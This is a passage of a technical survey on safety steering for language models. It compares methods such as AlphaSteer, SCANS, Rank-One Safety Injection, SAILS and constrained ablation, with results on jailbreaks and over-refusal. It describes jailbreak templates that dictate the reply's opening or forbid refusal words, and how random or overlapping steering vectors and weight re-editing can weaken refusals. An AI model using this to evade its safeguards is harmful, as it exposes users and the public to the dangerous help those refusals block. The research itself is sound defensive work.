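AlphaSteer therefore always moves the activation along a single direction, r, and w·h acts as a gradual, linear gate that sets how far. The gate can depend only on the activation's components in the 2,458 free dimensions, which do not restrict r.

Suppose the harmless activations are (4, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0). They span the plane of the first two axes, so only the third axis is free. Let the refusal vector be r = (0, 5, 0), and let one harmful activation be (4, 1, 2). Without the penalty, w = (0, 0, ½), and the harmful activation receives exactly r. The two harmless activations receive nothing, even though r lies in the protected plane. A new harmless activation of (4, 1, 0.4) would receive a fifth of r, because the harmless activations used to fit w had no third component.

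### AlphaSteer's results

Sheng and colleagues applied seven types of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions. Neither the questions nor the jailbreak types had appeared in the training data. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, including those on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level).

| Method | Attack success | Harmless XSTest questions answered | GSM8K | MATH |
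|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.4% | 97.2% | 96% | 67% |
| Refusal vector on every input | 0% | 71.6% | 1% | 2% |
| Conditional steering | 32.7% | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 2.7% | 95.6% | 95% | 65% |

AlphaSteer also cut attack success from about 75% to 2% in Gemma 2 9B and from about 50% to 8% in Llama-3.1-8B, again with little loss of utility.

The attack success rates without steering are probably too high, because the judge, GPT-4o, counted every answer that did not refuse as a successful attack. For example, one unsteered answer to an encoded request decodes to gibberish, which is not a refusal but would not help an attacker. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, AlphaSteer reduced attack success in Llama-3.1-8B from 29% to under 1%. Sheng and colleagues think Llama Guard 3 misses some harmful answers, but AlphaSteer improves safety with either judge.

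The protection can depend sharply on the steering strength. Against one version of FlipAttack, which scrambles the text of a request, Llama-3.1-8B refused 2% of the requests at a strength of 0.4 and 99% at the default of 0.5. In another test, an attacker with full access to the steered model optimised its prompts for 200 steps and succeeded 4.5% of the time, compared with 42.5% without steering. An attacker who used more steps might succeed more often.

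Sheng and colleagues also changed the share of dimensions that AlphaSteer treats as free in Llama-3.1-8B. Without steering, this model answered 92.4% of the XSTest questions and 81% of the GSM8K problems.

| Share treated as free | Free dimensions | Attack success | Harmless XSTest questions answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 410 | 18.2% | 92.8% | 81% |
| 30% | 1,229 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 80% |
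| 60% | 2,458 | 8.1% | 91.2% | 84% |
| 90% | 3,686 | 2.1% | 88.4% | 78% |
| 99% | 4,055 | 1.2% | 78.0% | 33% |

The gate works surprisingly well with only the 410 directions that harmless prompts use least. SafeSteer uses the directions with the largest singular values, and AlphaSteer uses those with the smallest eigenvalues. These choices are compatible because SafeSteer's directions describe the effect of a safety prefix, while AlphaSteer's describe ordinary activations. At the other end of the table, protecting 410 dimensions preserved most of the model's mathematical ability, but protecting 41 did not.

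Utility depends on how well the harmless prompts cover what users will ask. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 58% of the harmless XSTest questions. The prompts don't have to include every subject, though. When Sheng and colleagues left out all the mathematics problems, Llama's GSM8K score stayed at 84%, but Qwen's fell from 95% to 91%. The directions spanned by the remaining prompts held 92% of the squared length of the mathematics activations, compared with 97% when the problems were included.

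*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) objects that a d × d matrix has too many parameters to learn from limited data. The objection is weaker for the factored form, because the regression in effect learns only the vector w. But w can vary in 2,458 dimensions and the regression has only 2,000 harmful examples, so it could still overfit. The penalty limits overfitting, and the success against new types of attack suggests that it was not severe here.

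### When the gate is wrong

With conditional steering, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B solved none of the mathematics problems. Sheng and colleagues plotted the gate's scores for Llama and found that most of the mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold. The gate in that model opens when the score is low, and a score can be low simply because the activation has little component along the condition vector. The gate may have classified the mathematics problems as harmful because they resembled neither set of training prompts. More varied harmless training prompts might fix this, although a developer cannot anticipate every subject.

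Nearly all of SCANS's errors on XSTest can be attributed to misclassification by its gate, because the model's final behaviour closely follows the gate's decisions. On the benchmark's 200 harmful and 250 harmless questions, the gate had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.875, which implies that it missed about 10 harmful questions and flagged about 27 harmless ones. The steered Llama 2 7B failed to refuse 13 harmful questions and refused 23 harmless ones.

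Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Cao, Yang and Zhao found that raising it from 0.75 to 0.80 cut refusals of harmless questions from 9.2% to 3.6%, but also cut refusals of harmful ones from 93.5% to 71%. Lowering it to 0.60 made the model refuse every harmful question, but also 65.2% of the harmless ones, more than the 58% it refused without steering.

Missing a harmful request does more damage with a two-way gate than with an on-off gate. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests without steering, steering always works when the gate detects harm, and the gate misses 5% of harmful requests at random. An on-off gate leaves the model alone when it misses a request, so the model still refuses 90% of the missed requests, and 0.5% of all harmful requests succeed. A two-way gate subtracts refusal from the missed requests, so up to 5% of all harmful requests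 succeed. Llama 2 7B refused all of XSTest's harmful questions before SCANS was applied, so SCANS caused the 13 failures.

A test by Zeng and colleagues may contain a larger example. With SCANS on Qwen2.5-VL, only two of 280 attempts succeeded across seven of the eight forms of attack, but all 40 attempts succeeded with the eighth, UMK. They do not report what the gate did. The results are consistent with an attack that reliably made harmful inputs look harmless, but all 40 UMK attempts also succeeded without SCANS, so it is unclear whether the subtraction made matters worse.

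SafeSteer has the same weakness, but the effect varies with the classifier's confidence. If the classifier gives a harmful input a p of 0.05, the strength is −0.9, so SafeSteer drops the prefix and pushes the activation strongly away from safety. A p near 0.5 does less harm because it produces almost no steering. For languages in which models refuse poorly, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also steers according to a classifier, adding a harmfulness direction to activations classified as harmful and ablating it from the rest.

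AlphaSteer has no threshold, and for most mistakes its linear gate will add too much or too little of r. Nothing in the formula keeps w·h above zero, however, so an unusual input could in principle receive a push away from refusal. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues rule this out with a gate g between 0 and 1:

h′ = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

where T is any steering method. A logistic regression, which they fit after reducing the activations with PCA, computes g separately for each token. If it wrongly gives a harmful token a g of zero, the model simply behaves as it would have without steering. They report a better balance between reducing toxic text and preserving performance than with conditional steering or AlphaSteer.

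Gates are hardest to test near the boundary, where harmless and harmful requests share wording. SafeSteer's near-perfect AUROC was for telling jailbreaks apart from general visual questions, which is much easier. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) starts from harmful requests that a model has answered and generates 29 variations of each: 19 harmful rewordings, five harmless requests with the same structure, and five harmless requests that reuse the alarming words.

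*ALTSTEER* (2026) tested plain steering, conditional steering, AlphaSteer, and AdaSteer, which sets its strength using a harmfulness direction and a rejection direction. Steering that blocked reworded harmful requests could also make a model refuse many similar harmless ones, even when the model's MMLU score barely changed.

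## Training the subspace or writing it into the weights

Most of the methods so far extract directions from recorded activations and apply them with extra code while the model runs. Developers can instead train the directions by gradient descent, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for refusal cones. Developers can also write a low-rank change into the model's weights, which makes the change permanent.

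Training a subspace is worth considering when extraction fails, as it did for Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector. But training usually needs more data, and it may find a subspace that the model did not previously use for the target behaviour.

### Activation rank and weight rank

A method's activation rank is the number of dimensions in which it can change the activation at a given layer. Weight rank describes a change to a weight matrix. A change ΔW has rank r if building it takes r products of a column and a row:

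ΔW = b₁a₁ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ

For an input x, the matrix's output changes by b₁(a₁·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x). The b vectors set the directions of the change, and the a vectors determine its size for each input.

If the matrix writes directly to the residual stream, a rank-one change moves its output along one direction, so the weight change and the activation change have the same rank at that point. A nonlinear function in between can make the ranks differ. Suppose a rank-one change to the first matrix of an MLP adds the same amount t to two neurons with values 1 and −1, and the MLP then replaces negative values with zero. The neurons output (1, 0) without the change, (1.5, 0) if t = 0.5, and (3, 1) if t = 2. The differences from the original output, (0.5, 0) and (2, 1), point in different directions, so the rank-one weight change produces a two-dimensional change in the activations.

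Evidence that refusal takes up one dimension of a model's activations does not show that a rank-one weight change can teach a model to refuse.

### LoReFT

Wu and colleagues introduced Low-rank Linear Subspace ReFT, or LoReFT, in *ReFT* (2024). It trains a subspace of the activations and leaves the model's weights alone. At the chosen layers, it replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

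The r rows of R have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Rh gives the coordinates of the activation h in the subspace they span. LoReFT replaces these coordinates with Wh + b and leaves the rest of the activation at that layer unchanged.

For example, let R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 0.5, 0) and b = 1. The activation (5, 4, 2) has coordinate 5 in the subspace. Its new coordinate is computed from the second entry as 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. This replaces the first entry and leaves the others unchanged, so the activation becomes (3, 4, 2).

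The rank r therefore limits how many coordinates LoReFT can change, but not how much of the activation it can use to compute them. Ordinary steering methods are special cases of LoReFT. Setting W = R adds the fixed vector Rᵀb, and setting W and b to zero ablates the subspace. AlphaSteer's update is also a rank-one LoReFT edit, because it moves every activation along one direction by an amount that depends linearly on the activation.

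Training adjusts R, W and b to make the example answers more probable. On commonsense questions, LoReFT raised Llama-3 8B's average accuracy to 86.6%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune weights, reached 80.8% and trained about 27 times as many parameters. On arithmetic with the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, LoReFT scored 42.6% and LoRA scored 46.9%. *ReFT* suggests that the effect fades over long answers, because LoReFT edits only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt.

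These tests did not measure safety, but one measured instruction-following, which is a similarly broad behaviour. After LoReFT was trained on 1,000 examples with a base Llama-2 7B model, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 82% of the time. *ReFT* acknowledges that the edits may work by creating new causal pathways in the model, so this result does not show that instruction-following already occupied the trained subspace.

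*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that LoReFT is still a competitive baseline at rank four on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In a model of width 4,096, a rank-four edit has about 33,000 trainable parameters per layer, eight times as many as a single steering vector.

### Rank-One Safety Injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, write a refusal direction into the weights without any training. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection, changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

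W′ = W + αŝw̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the difference-in-means direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, rescaled to length 1. The vector w̄ is the average of W's rows, and α sets the strength. Each matrix receives a rank-one change, and all the changes shift the activations along the same direction.

For an input x, the output gains α(w̄·x)ŝ. Since w̄ is the average row, w̄·x is the average entry of the original output. If that output is (4, 1, 1), α = 0.5 and ŝ = (0, 1, 0), the average is 2 and the new output is (4, 2, 1). But an output of (−4, −1, −1) has an average of −2 and would become (−4, −2, −1), which pushes it away from refusal.

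Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the update as a small, consistent push towards safety. It is consistent only if the average entry usually has the same sign, and the average entry has no obvious connection with safety. Rotating the residual stream would change the average without changing the original model's behaviour. Comparing w̄ with a random vector of the same length would show whether the choice of w̄ matters.

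Still, the method worked on the tested models. The table shows percentages before and after the change. The jailbreaks come from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Jailbreak success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 | 68.0 → 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100 | 100 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 | 71.8 → 71.9 |
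| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 | 61.6 → 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 | 45.8 → 45.3 |

Most of these models had little room to improve on plain harmful requests, so the jailbreak results are more informative. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, few of which look dangerous. The method has no gate to detect harm, and steering without a gate made Llama-3.1-8B refuse nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions. A smaller push may avoid that, but Alpaca is too easy a test to confirm it.

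Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried to restore refusal in the Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to comply with every request. These models refuse too rarely to give a clear refusal direction, so the researchers added a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests, extracted the direction, and removed the prompt for testing. The 8-billion-parameter Dolphin model then gave safe responses to 100% of plain harmful requests, up from 65.8%, but one family of jailbreaks still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%. Directions extracted without the system prompt made three of the four Dolphin models less safe on plain requests.

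### Steer2Edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, also make rank-one weight changes without training, but they choose which attention heads and MLP neurons to edit. For a component with output weights Wᵢ, the change is

ΔWᵢ = λᵢv̂ᵢk̂ᵢᵀ, where k̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀvᵢ / ‖Wᵢᵀvᵢ‖

The steering vector vᵢ is a difference in means for that layer's attention or MLP output, and v̂ᵢ is vᵢ scaled to unit length. With this choice of k̂ᵢ, the edit is proportional to the component's existing output along vᵢ. A positive λᵢ strengthens that contribution and a negative one weakens it.

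To set λᵢ, Sun and colleagues calculate gᵢ, the cosine similarity between vᵢ and the component's output for an average input:

λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a component is edited only if the absolute value of its similarity exceeds 0.16. A similarity of 0.2 gives λ = 1, −0.18 gives λ = −0.5, and 0.1 gives λ = 0.

Steer2Edit raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average refusal rate under two jailbreak methods from 49.9% to 88.2%. Average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks fell from 35.5% to 28.0%, and false refusals on a set of borderline requests rose from 60.1% to 66.4%. Ordinary steering with a similar false refusal rate reached only 60.5% refusal under attack, so Steer2Edit had a much better trade-off, though it still reduced accuracy by about a fifth. The loss of accuracy was larger in the 70-billion-parameter version, from 51.8% to 35.7%, but negligible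 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The input side of the edit affected utility more than safety. When Sun and colleagues replaced k̂ᵢ with the component's average input, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused almost as often, but benchmark accuracy fell to 21.8%. They also fine-tuned the model with rank-one LoRA on the refusing answers they had used to find the steering vectors, with almost no effect. More data or longer training might have helped, but these results show that two weight changes of the same rank can have very different effects.

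### SAILS and sparse features

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a low-rank change to it. Leaving out a scaling factor, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows. In the usual setup, A starts with random values and B at zero, so training has to find the directions in which to change the output.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAILS, a method meant to give LoRA a better starting point. SAILS uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a much larger dictionary. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and most of these values are zero. The decoder holds one direction for each feature. Ideally, each feature represents a single concept, even if the model's own neurons respond to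 several.

SAILS compares feature strengths on safe and unsafe responses and keeps the features that differ most. It then applies PCA to their decoder directions and uses the leading components as the initial columns of B. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual and can change B. The starting subspace therefore comes from activations, but SAILS trains a change to the weights.

Wang, Ma and colleagues used rank 16 and trained base models on 11,532 examples of safe responses to hostile prompts, plus 2,883 general instructions. The table shows what percentage of responses to the hostile test prompts a judge rated as safe. DoRA is a variant of LoRA. The last row gives results for the developers' own chat models, which had further training, including reinforcement learning.

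| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.8 | 57.6 | 62.0 |
| Safety prompt only | 88.0 | 94.2 | 90.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2 | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| LoRA | 87.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| DoRA | 89.0 | 86.0 | 89.6 |
| SAILS | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| Developers' chat model | 94.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 |

It is unclear which matrices they trained. Their settings list adapters only on the attention output matrices of four or five layers, which would contain about 0.01% of the parameters in Gemma 2 2B. But they report 0.24%, which is about what rank-16 adapters on all four attention matrices in every layer would need. Some of those matrices do not write directly to the residual stream, so their weight rank would not limit the activation rank.

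### Does entanglement explain LoRA's shortfall?

Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that LoRA does poorly because safety directions are entangled with unrelated concepts, which makes the right subspace hard to find. But in their results, LoRA's safety rate was within 1.6 points of full fine-tuning's in every model. Full fine-tuning does not have to find a small subspace, yet it fell 6.4 to 7.6 points short of SAILS. Most of LoRA's shortfall on this test must therefore come from something that affects both methods. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on a separate set of harmful instructions, so its limited rank may matter more for unfamiliar requests.

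Their theoretical argument does not settle the question either. They prove that a difference in means recovers an r-dimensional safety subspace with an error of √(r − 1), regardless of the amount of data, while a good enough sparse autoencoder can make the error arbitrarily small. The difference in means has this error because it is a single vector, which spans only one dimension. For example, if the safety features lie exactly along the first two axes, with no entanglement, the mean difference might be (1, 1, 0), which misses one dimension of the plane. The theorem does not apply to SVD or a refusal cone, which can extract several directions from ordinary activations, or to LoRA, which also learns several.

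The baselines omit a direct test, which would start LoRA's B matrix from the SVD of ordinary activation differences. They also omit a run that starts B from random perpendicular directions of the same length, which would show whether LoRA simply benefits from a B that does not start at zero.

The features may also be less specific to safety than the argument requires. The "top feature percentage" is set to 30%. If this means 30% of the 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B, PCA starts with about 4,900 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Its leading components might then reflect the dictionary in general rather than the features that distinguish safe responses.

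Some evidence suggests that the starting directions are useful. During training, the subspace rotated by an average of 41° to 54°, depending on the model. When a penalty held the rotation to about 10° in Gemma 2 2B, the safety rate was still 95.2%, well above ordinary LoRA's. With the same penalty but without these starting directions, the rate was 90.4%. Sparse features may therefore help, but the experiment does not show that they do so by removing entanglement.

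Some of the gain may come from incoherent replies rather than useful refusals. In one published example, the reply to a request about drug smuggling is a question about the user's favourite superhero, followed by confused apologies. This is harmless, but a developer would not want it. The capability benchmarks would not reveal the problem because they consist of short multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

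Wang, Ma and colleagues also varied the rank in Gemma 2 2B. The safety rate was 86.2% at rank 1, 91.5% at rank 4, 92.2% at rank 8, 96.8% at rank 16 and 92.4% at rank 32. However, the table also gives the share of responses with the worst possible harmfulness score. At ranks 4 and 8, this share and the safety rate add up to more than 100%, so at least one number in each of those rows must be wrong.

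Even if the pattern holds, it does not contradict the evidence that refusal can be one-dimensional. That evidence comes from chat models that can already refuse, while SAILS has to train a base model both to recognise harmful requests and to answer them differently.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning a chat model for an ordinary task can weaken its refusals, especially if harmful examples get into the data. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSF*, try to restore them with Low-Rank Safety Subspace Fusion. They compare the original model's weights with those of a deliberately unsafe copy, and call the difference δ the safety vector. They then add part of it to the fine-tuned model:

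W_repaired = W_tuned + αPδ

To find P, they run the original model on 128 harmful questions with safe refusals, record each weight matrix's outputs and apply SVD to them. P projects onto the top r output directions, with more emphasis on those with the largest singular values. The subspace comes from activations, but they apply P to a difference between weights, so the resulting weight change has rank at most r.

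Zhou and colleagues choose r separately for each matrix. They keep enough directions to reach a set fraction of the total entropy, −Σpᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is direction i's share of the squared singular values. This rule tends to keep more directions than a variance threshold would. For example, if three directions have shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, each contributes a third of the entropy, so reaching 70% of the entropy takes all three, while the largest two already cover 75% of the variance.

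At a threshold of 90%, the fraction of directions kept differed by more than 30 percentage points between two matrices in the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B. So at least one of them must have kept more than 30% of its directions, or hundreds of dimensions, which is low rank only compared with the full matrix.

After fine-tuning on a question-classification task with some harmful examples mixed in, Llama 3.1 8B refused between 4% and 49% of the questions in three harmful test sets. The repair raised the refusal rates to at least 99%, while task accuracy went from 63% to 64%. An earlier method that adds the safety vector without projecting it reduced accuracy to 25%. Across the main tests, the repaired models refused 93–100% of harmful questions. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused harmless questions, and their contrast does not show that the directions they kept are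 specific to safety.

### Reversibility, data and strength

| Method | What it changes | Rank | Main data | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | Activations | Chosen in advance, such as 4 | Example answers | Learned |
| Rank-One Safety Injection | Weights | 1 per matrix | 50 pairs of instructions | Set by α |
| Steer2Edit | Weights | 1 per component | The model's own answers, sorted by behaviour | Set by ρ and α |
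| SAILS | Weights | 16 per matrix | About 14,400 training examples and a sparse autoencoder | Learned |
| Low-Rank Safety Subspace Fusion | Weights | Different for each matrix | 128 questions with refusals, and an unsafe copy of the model | Set by α |

These methods' results are not directly comparable because the models started from very different levels of safety. A base model that gives unsafe answers to almost half of hostile prompts has much more room to improve than a chat model that already refuses 98% of harmful requests.

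Activation edits are the easiest to reverse because a developer can stop applying them. To undo a weight change, a developer needs the original weights or a record of the change. A record of a low-rank change takes little storage. For example, a rank-one change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers, compared with almost 17 million for the whole matrix. Developers can also keep a LoRA change separate and turn it off when they do not need it, or merge it into the weights to avoid extra computation.

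Writing the steering into a model's weights is useful when a developer releases them, because users may not run separate steering code. But it offers little protection against someone who edits the weights again. Rank-One Safety Injection adds to a matrix's output only along ŝ, so ablating that direction would remove the whole addition.

Steering activations also gives finer control over strength, which a developer can vary with each request or even each token. Once a developer merges a change into the weights, every request passes through the same matrices. The size of the effect can still depend on the input, as in Steer2Edit, but a single matrix cannot reproduce the on-off gate of conditional steering, because a threshold is not a linear function.

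## Removing the part of a steering vector that weakens safety

Developers also steer models for purposes unrelated to safety, such as shortening answers or keeping them in a fixed format. A vector for one of these purposes can weaken refusal as a side effect. Researchers have therefore looked for a small part of the vector, ideally a single direction, that causes this effect, so that they can remove it before adding the rest to the model's activations.

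### Harmless aims, weaker refusals

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two vectors that a developer might use, both extracted from harmless data. The compliance vector makes a model refuse fewer innocent requests, and the JSON vector makes it answer in JSON. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but also raised the share of direct harmful requests that the model answered from 0% to 11.5%. The compliance vector raised that share from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B. Steering also helped an automated jailbreak method, which succeeded against Llama 2 7B 77% of the time without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

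The compliance result is unsurprising, because that vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. To explain the JSON result, Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering weakens safety mostly through its effect on the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has written "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse, while one that has opened a JSON object usually fills it in. When they compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token of some harmful answers, the predictions differed most over the first few tokens.

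Steering a model towards even an admirable trait can weaken its safety. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that steering Llama-3.1-8B towards conscientiousness moves its activations further away from refusal than steering towards any other personality trait tested.

Li and colleagues measured the problem more broadly, with vectors for nine behaviours in six models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each steered model 100 harmful requests, both alone and inside two simple jailbreak templates. One template dictates the opening sentence of the reply, and the other forbids apologies and typical refusal words.

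Steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector. The changes were usually below 15 points when requests had no template. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made attacks more successful, which makes sense because both traits involve going along with people. But a vector for coordinating with other AIs made attacks less successful, so we can't reliably predict a vector's effect on safety from the name of the behaviour it targets.

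### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a better predictor of how steering affects attack success. For each vector, they calculated how fast attack success rose as they increased the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5. With the template that dictates the opening sentence, cosine similarity explained 85–91% of the variation in this rate between vectors in five of the six models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, attack success rose by about 12.5 more percentage points per unit of strength for vectors whose similarity was 0.1 lower.

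In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, the similarity explained only 2% of the variation with this template, but much more with the other template and with no template. Each of these regressions has just nine points, one per behaviour, so a few extreme vectors could account for much of the fit.

Li and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from their vectors, which should repair the damage if the overlap causes it. The average change in attack success shrank by only 11–25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 2.5 14B, with the dictated opening, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

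One possible reason the overlap predicts the damage so well yet accounts for so little of it is that the measured refusal direction r is an imperfect estimate of the direction that matters. Suppose refusal depends on the activation's component along w, and r has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with w. Let every steering vector have a component of −c along w, where c varies, and let the rest of the vector be at right angles to both w and r. The vector's inner product with r is then −0.5c, which predicts the damage perfectly. But subtracting the component along r leaves a component of −0.75c along w, so three-quarters of the damage remains.

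In this example, subtraction repairs a share of the damage equal to the squared cosine similarity between r and w. Li and colleagues typically found a repair of one-fifth, which would correspond to a similarity of about 0.45.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may involve several directions, in which case a vector at right angles to one of them can still oppose the others. Later layers may also rebuild the component that the subtraction removed. Both explanations are consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that one direction is enough to control safety refusal, because a vector may also weaken refusal along other directions.

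Subtraction works when the measured direction accounts for most of the damage. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) reports that subtraction undid an average of 82% of the added risk from vectors that someone had tampered with and that overlapped heavily with refusal, while it barely changed ordinary vectors.

### Random vectors

Vectors that hardly overlap with the refusal direction can weaken refusal too. Random vectors are an example, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random vector's cosine similarity with any given direction is typically only about 0.01 or 0.02. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations of several open models that had refused every harmful request in the test. The models then gave harmful answers 1–13% of the time, depending on the model and the request.

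Steering Llama-3.1-8B with sparse autoencoder features for harmless concepts, such as brand identity, carried a similar risk. The 30 most harmful of the 1,000 features tested had an average cosine similarity of just 0.027 with the refusal direction.

The vectors added in the main tests were large, half to three-quarters as long as a typical activation, although Llama-3.1-8B lost less than one point on MMLU at that length. Some of the risk may come from adding any sufficiently large vector, regardless of its direction. If so, overlap explains only part of the risk, which is still compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that overlap predicts which of their difference-in-means vectors do the most damage.

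The damage is also hard to test for. The most harmful feature affected 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that weakened refusal in one category of harm often had little effect in another. A developer who checked a new vector on ten harmful requests could easily miss the problem.

### Constrained ablation

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which direction to remove from each steering vector instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. They call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to the conditional steering of the same name. Given a steering vector v and a learned direction r of length 1, they calculate

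ṽ = v − r(r·v)

v* = ṽ · ‖v‖/‖ṽ‖

The second step restores the vector's original length. For example, if v = (4, 3, 0) and r = (0, 1, 0), then ṽ = (4, 0, 0) and v* = (5, 0, 0).

Training has to find an r that restores refusal of harmful requests without losing the intended effect or causing false refusals. To measure refusal, Li and Kasneci collect a set R of tokens that are common in each model's refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". They then compare two models' probabilities for those tokens:

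D_R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)], summed over the tokens s in R

Suppose a refusal token has a probability of 0.8 in model p and 0.4 in model q. It contributes 0.8 × log 2 = 0.55 to the measure. If its probability in q is 0.9 instead, it contributes −0.09. The measure is therefore positive when q is less likely to refuse than p, and can be negative when q is more likely to refuse.

There are three losses:

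- **Safety:** on harmful requests, D_R(unsteered‖steered), which is high if steering has made refusal tokens less likely.
- **Effect:** on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model steered with v* and the model steered with v, over the whole vocabulary.
- **False refusal:** on harmless requests, D_R(steered‖unsteered), which is high if steering has made refusal tokens more likely.

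The method minimises the safety loss while keeping the other two within limits, ε_e for the effect and ε_f for false refusals. Li and Kasneci set ε_f to zero. They turn this into a single objective by giving each limit a weight:

L_safety + λ_e(L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f(L_false refusal − ε_f)

This is a primal-dual method, which alternates between two kinds of update. The primal update changes r by gradient descent to lower the objective, then rescales it to length 1. The dual update changes the weights:

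λ ← max(0, λ + η(L − ε))

where η is a step size. A weight rises while its loss is over the limit and falls once the loss is under it. With η = 0.1 and a limit of 0.003, for example, an effect loss of 0.103 raises λ_e by 0.01. The next primal update then gives slightly more priority to preserving the effect. Because of this, nobody has to choose fixed weights in advance, though the limits still need choosing. The problem is not convex, so training may settle on a direction that is not the best one.

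Li and Kasneci train on 1,844 harmful requests, either plain or inside one of three jailbreak templates. They also use 1,000 harmless requests that look toxic and that other models tend to refuse. During training, they add the vector at a small positive or negative strength, usually ±0.5.

The safety loss covers only the first four tokens of a reply. This fits Xiong and colleagues' account of where the damage happens, but the loss could miss replies that begin with a warning and then comply, which Korznikov and colleagues observed in a steered Llama model. Li and Kasneci's final tests would catch such replies because a judge scores the response itself.

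### Results at strength 1

Li and Kasneci mainly tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, because these behaviours respond well to steering. They tried harmful requests alone and with six kinds of jailbreak, three of which had not appeared in training. The table shows the average attack success rate in per cent, with the worst combination of behaviour and attack in brackets.

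| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Refusal direction subtracted | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Constrained ablation | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Subtracting the refusal direction recovered nearly half of the lost safety in Qwen2.5-14B but little in the other two models. Constrained ablation recovered nearly all of it in Llama and left both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. Constrained ablation also worked against the unfamiliar attacks. Under AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreaks, the original vectors raised attack success in Qwen2.5-14B by 36.7 points, while the treated vectors raised it by 2.5.

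At strength 1.5, the treated vectors raised attack success by less than five points on average across the three behaviours, for every model and attack. The increase could be larger for individual behaviours. In Llama, the treated corrigibility vector raised the success rate of attacks that dictate the opening of the reply by 12.5 points compared with no steering, while the original vector raised it by 47.2 points.

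Constrained ablation changed false refusals little, with no consistent increase on ordinary instructions. On XSTest's harmless questions, the original vectors at strength 1 had lowered Llama's false refusal rate by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points, and constrained ablation reversed most of that improvement. The highest rate for any vector treated this way occurred at strength −1 and was 3.2 points above the unsteered model's.

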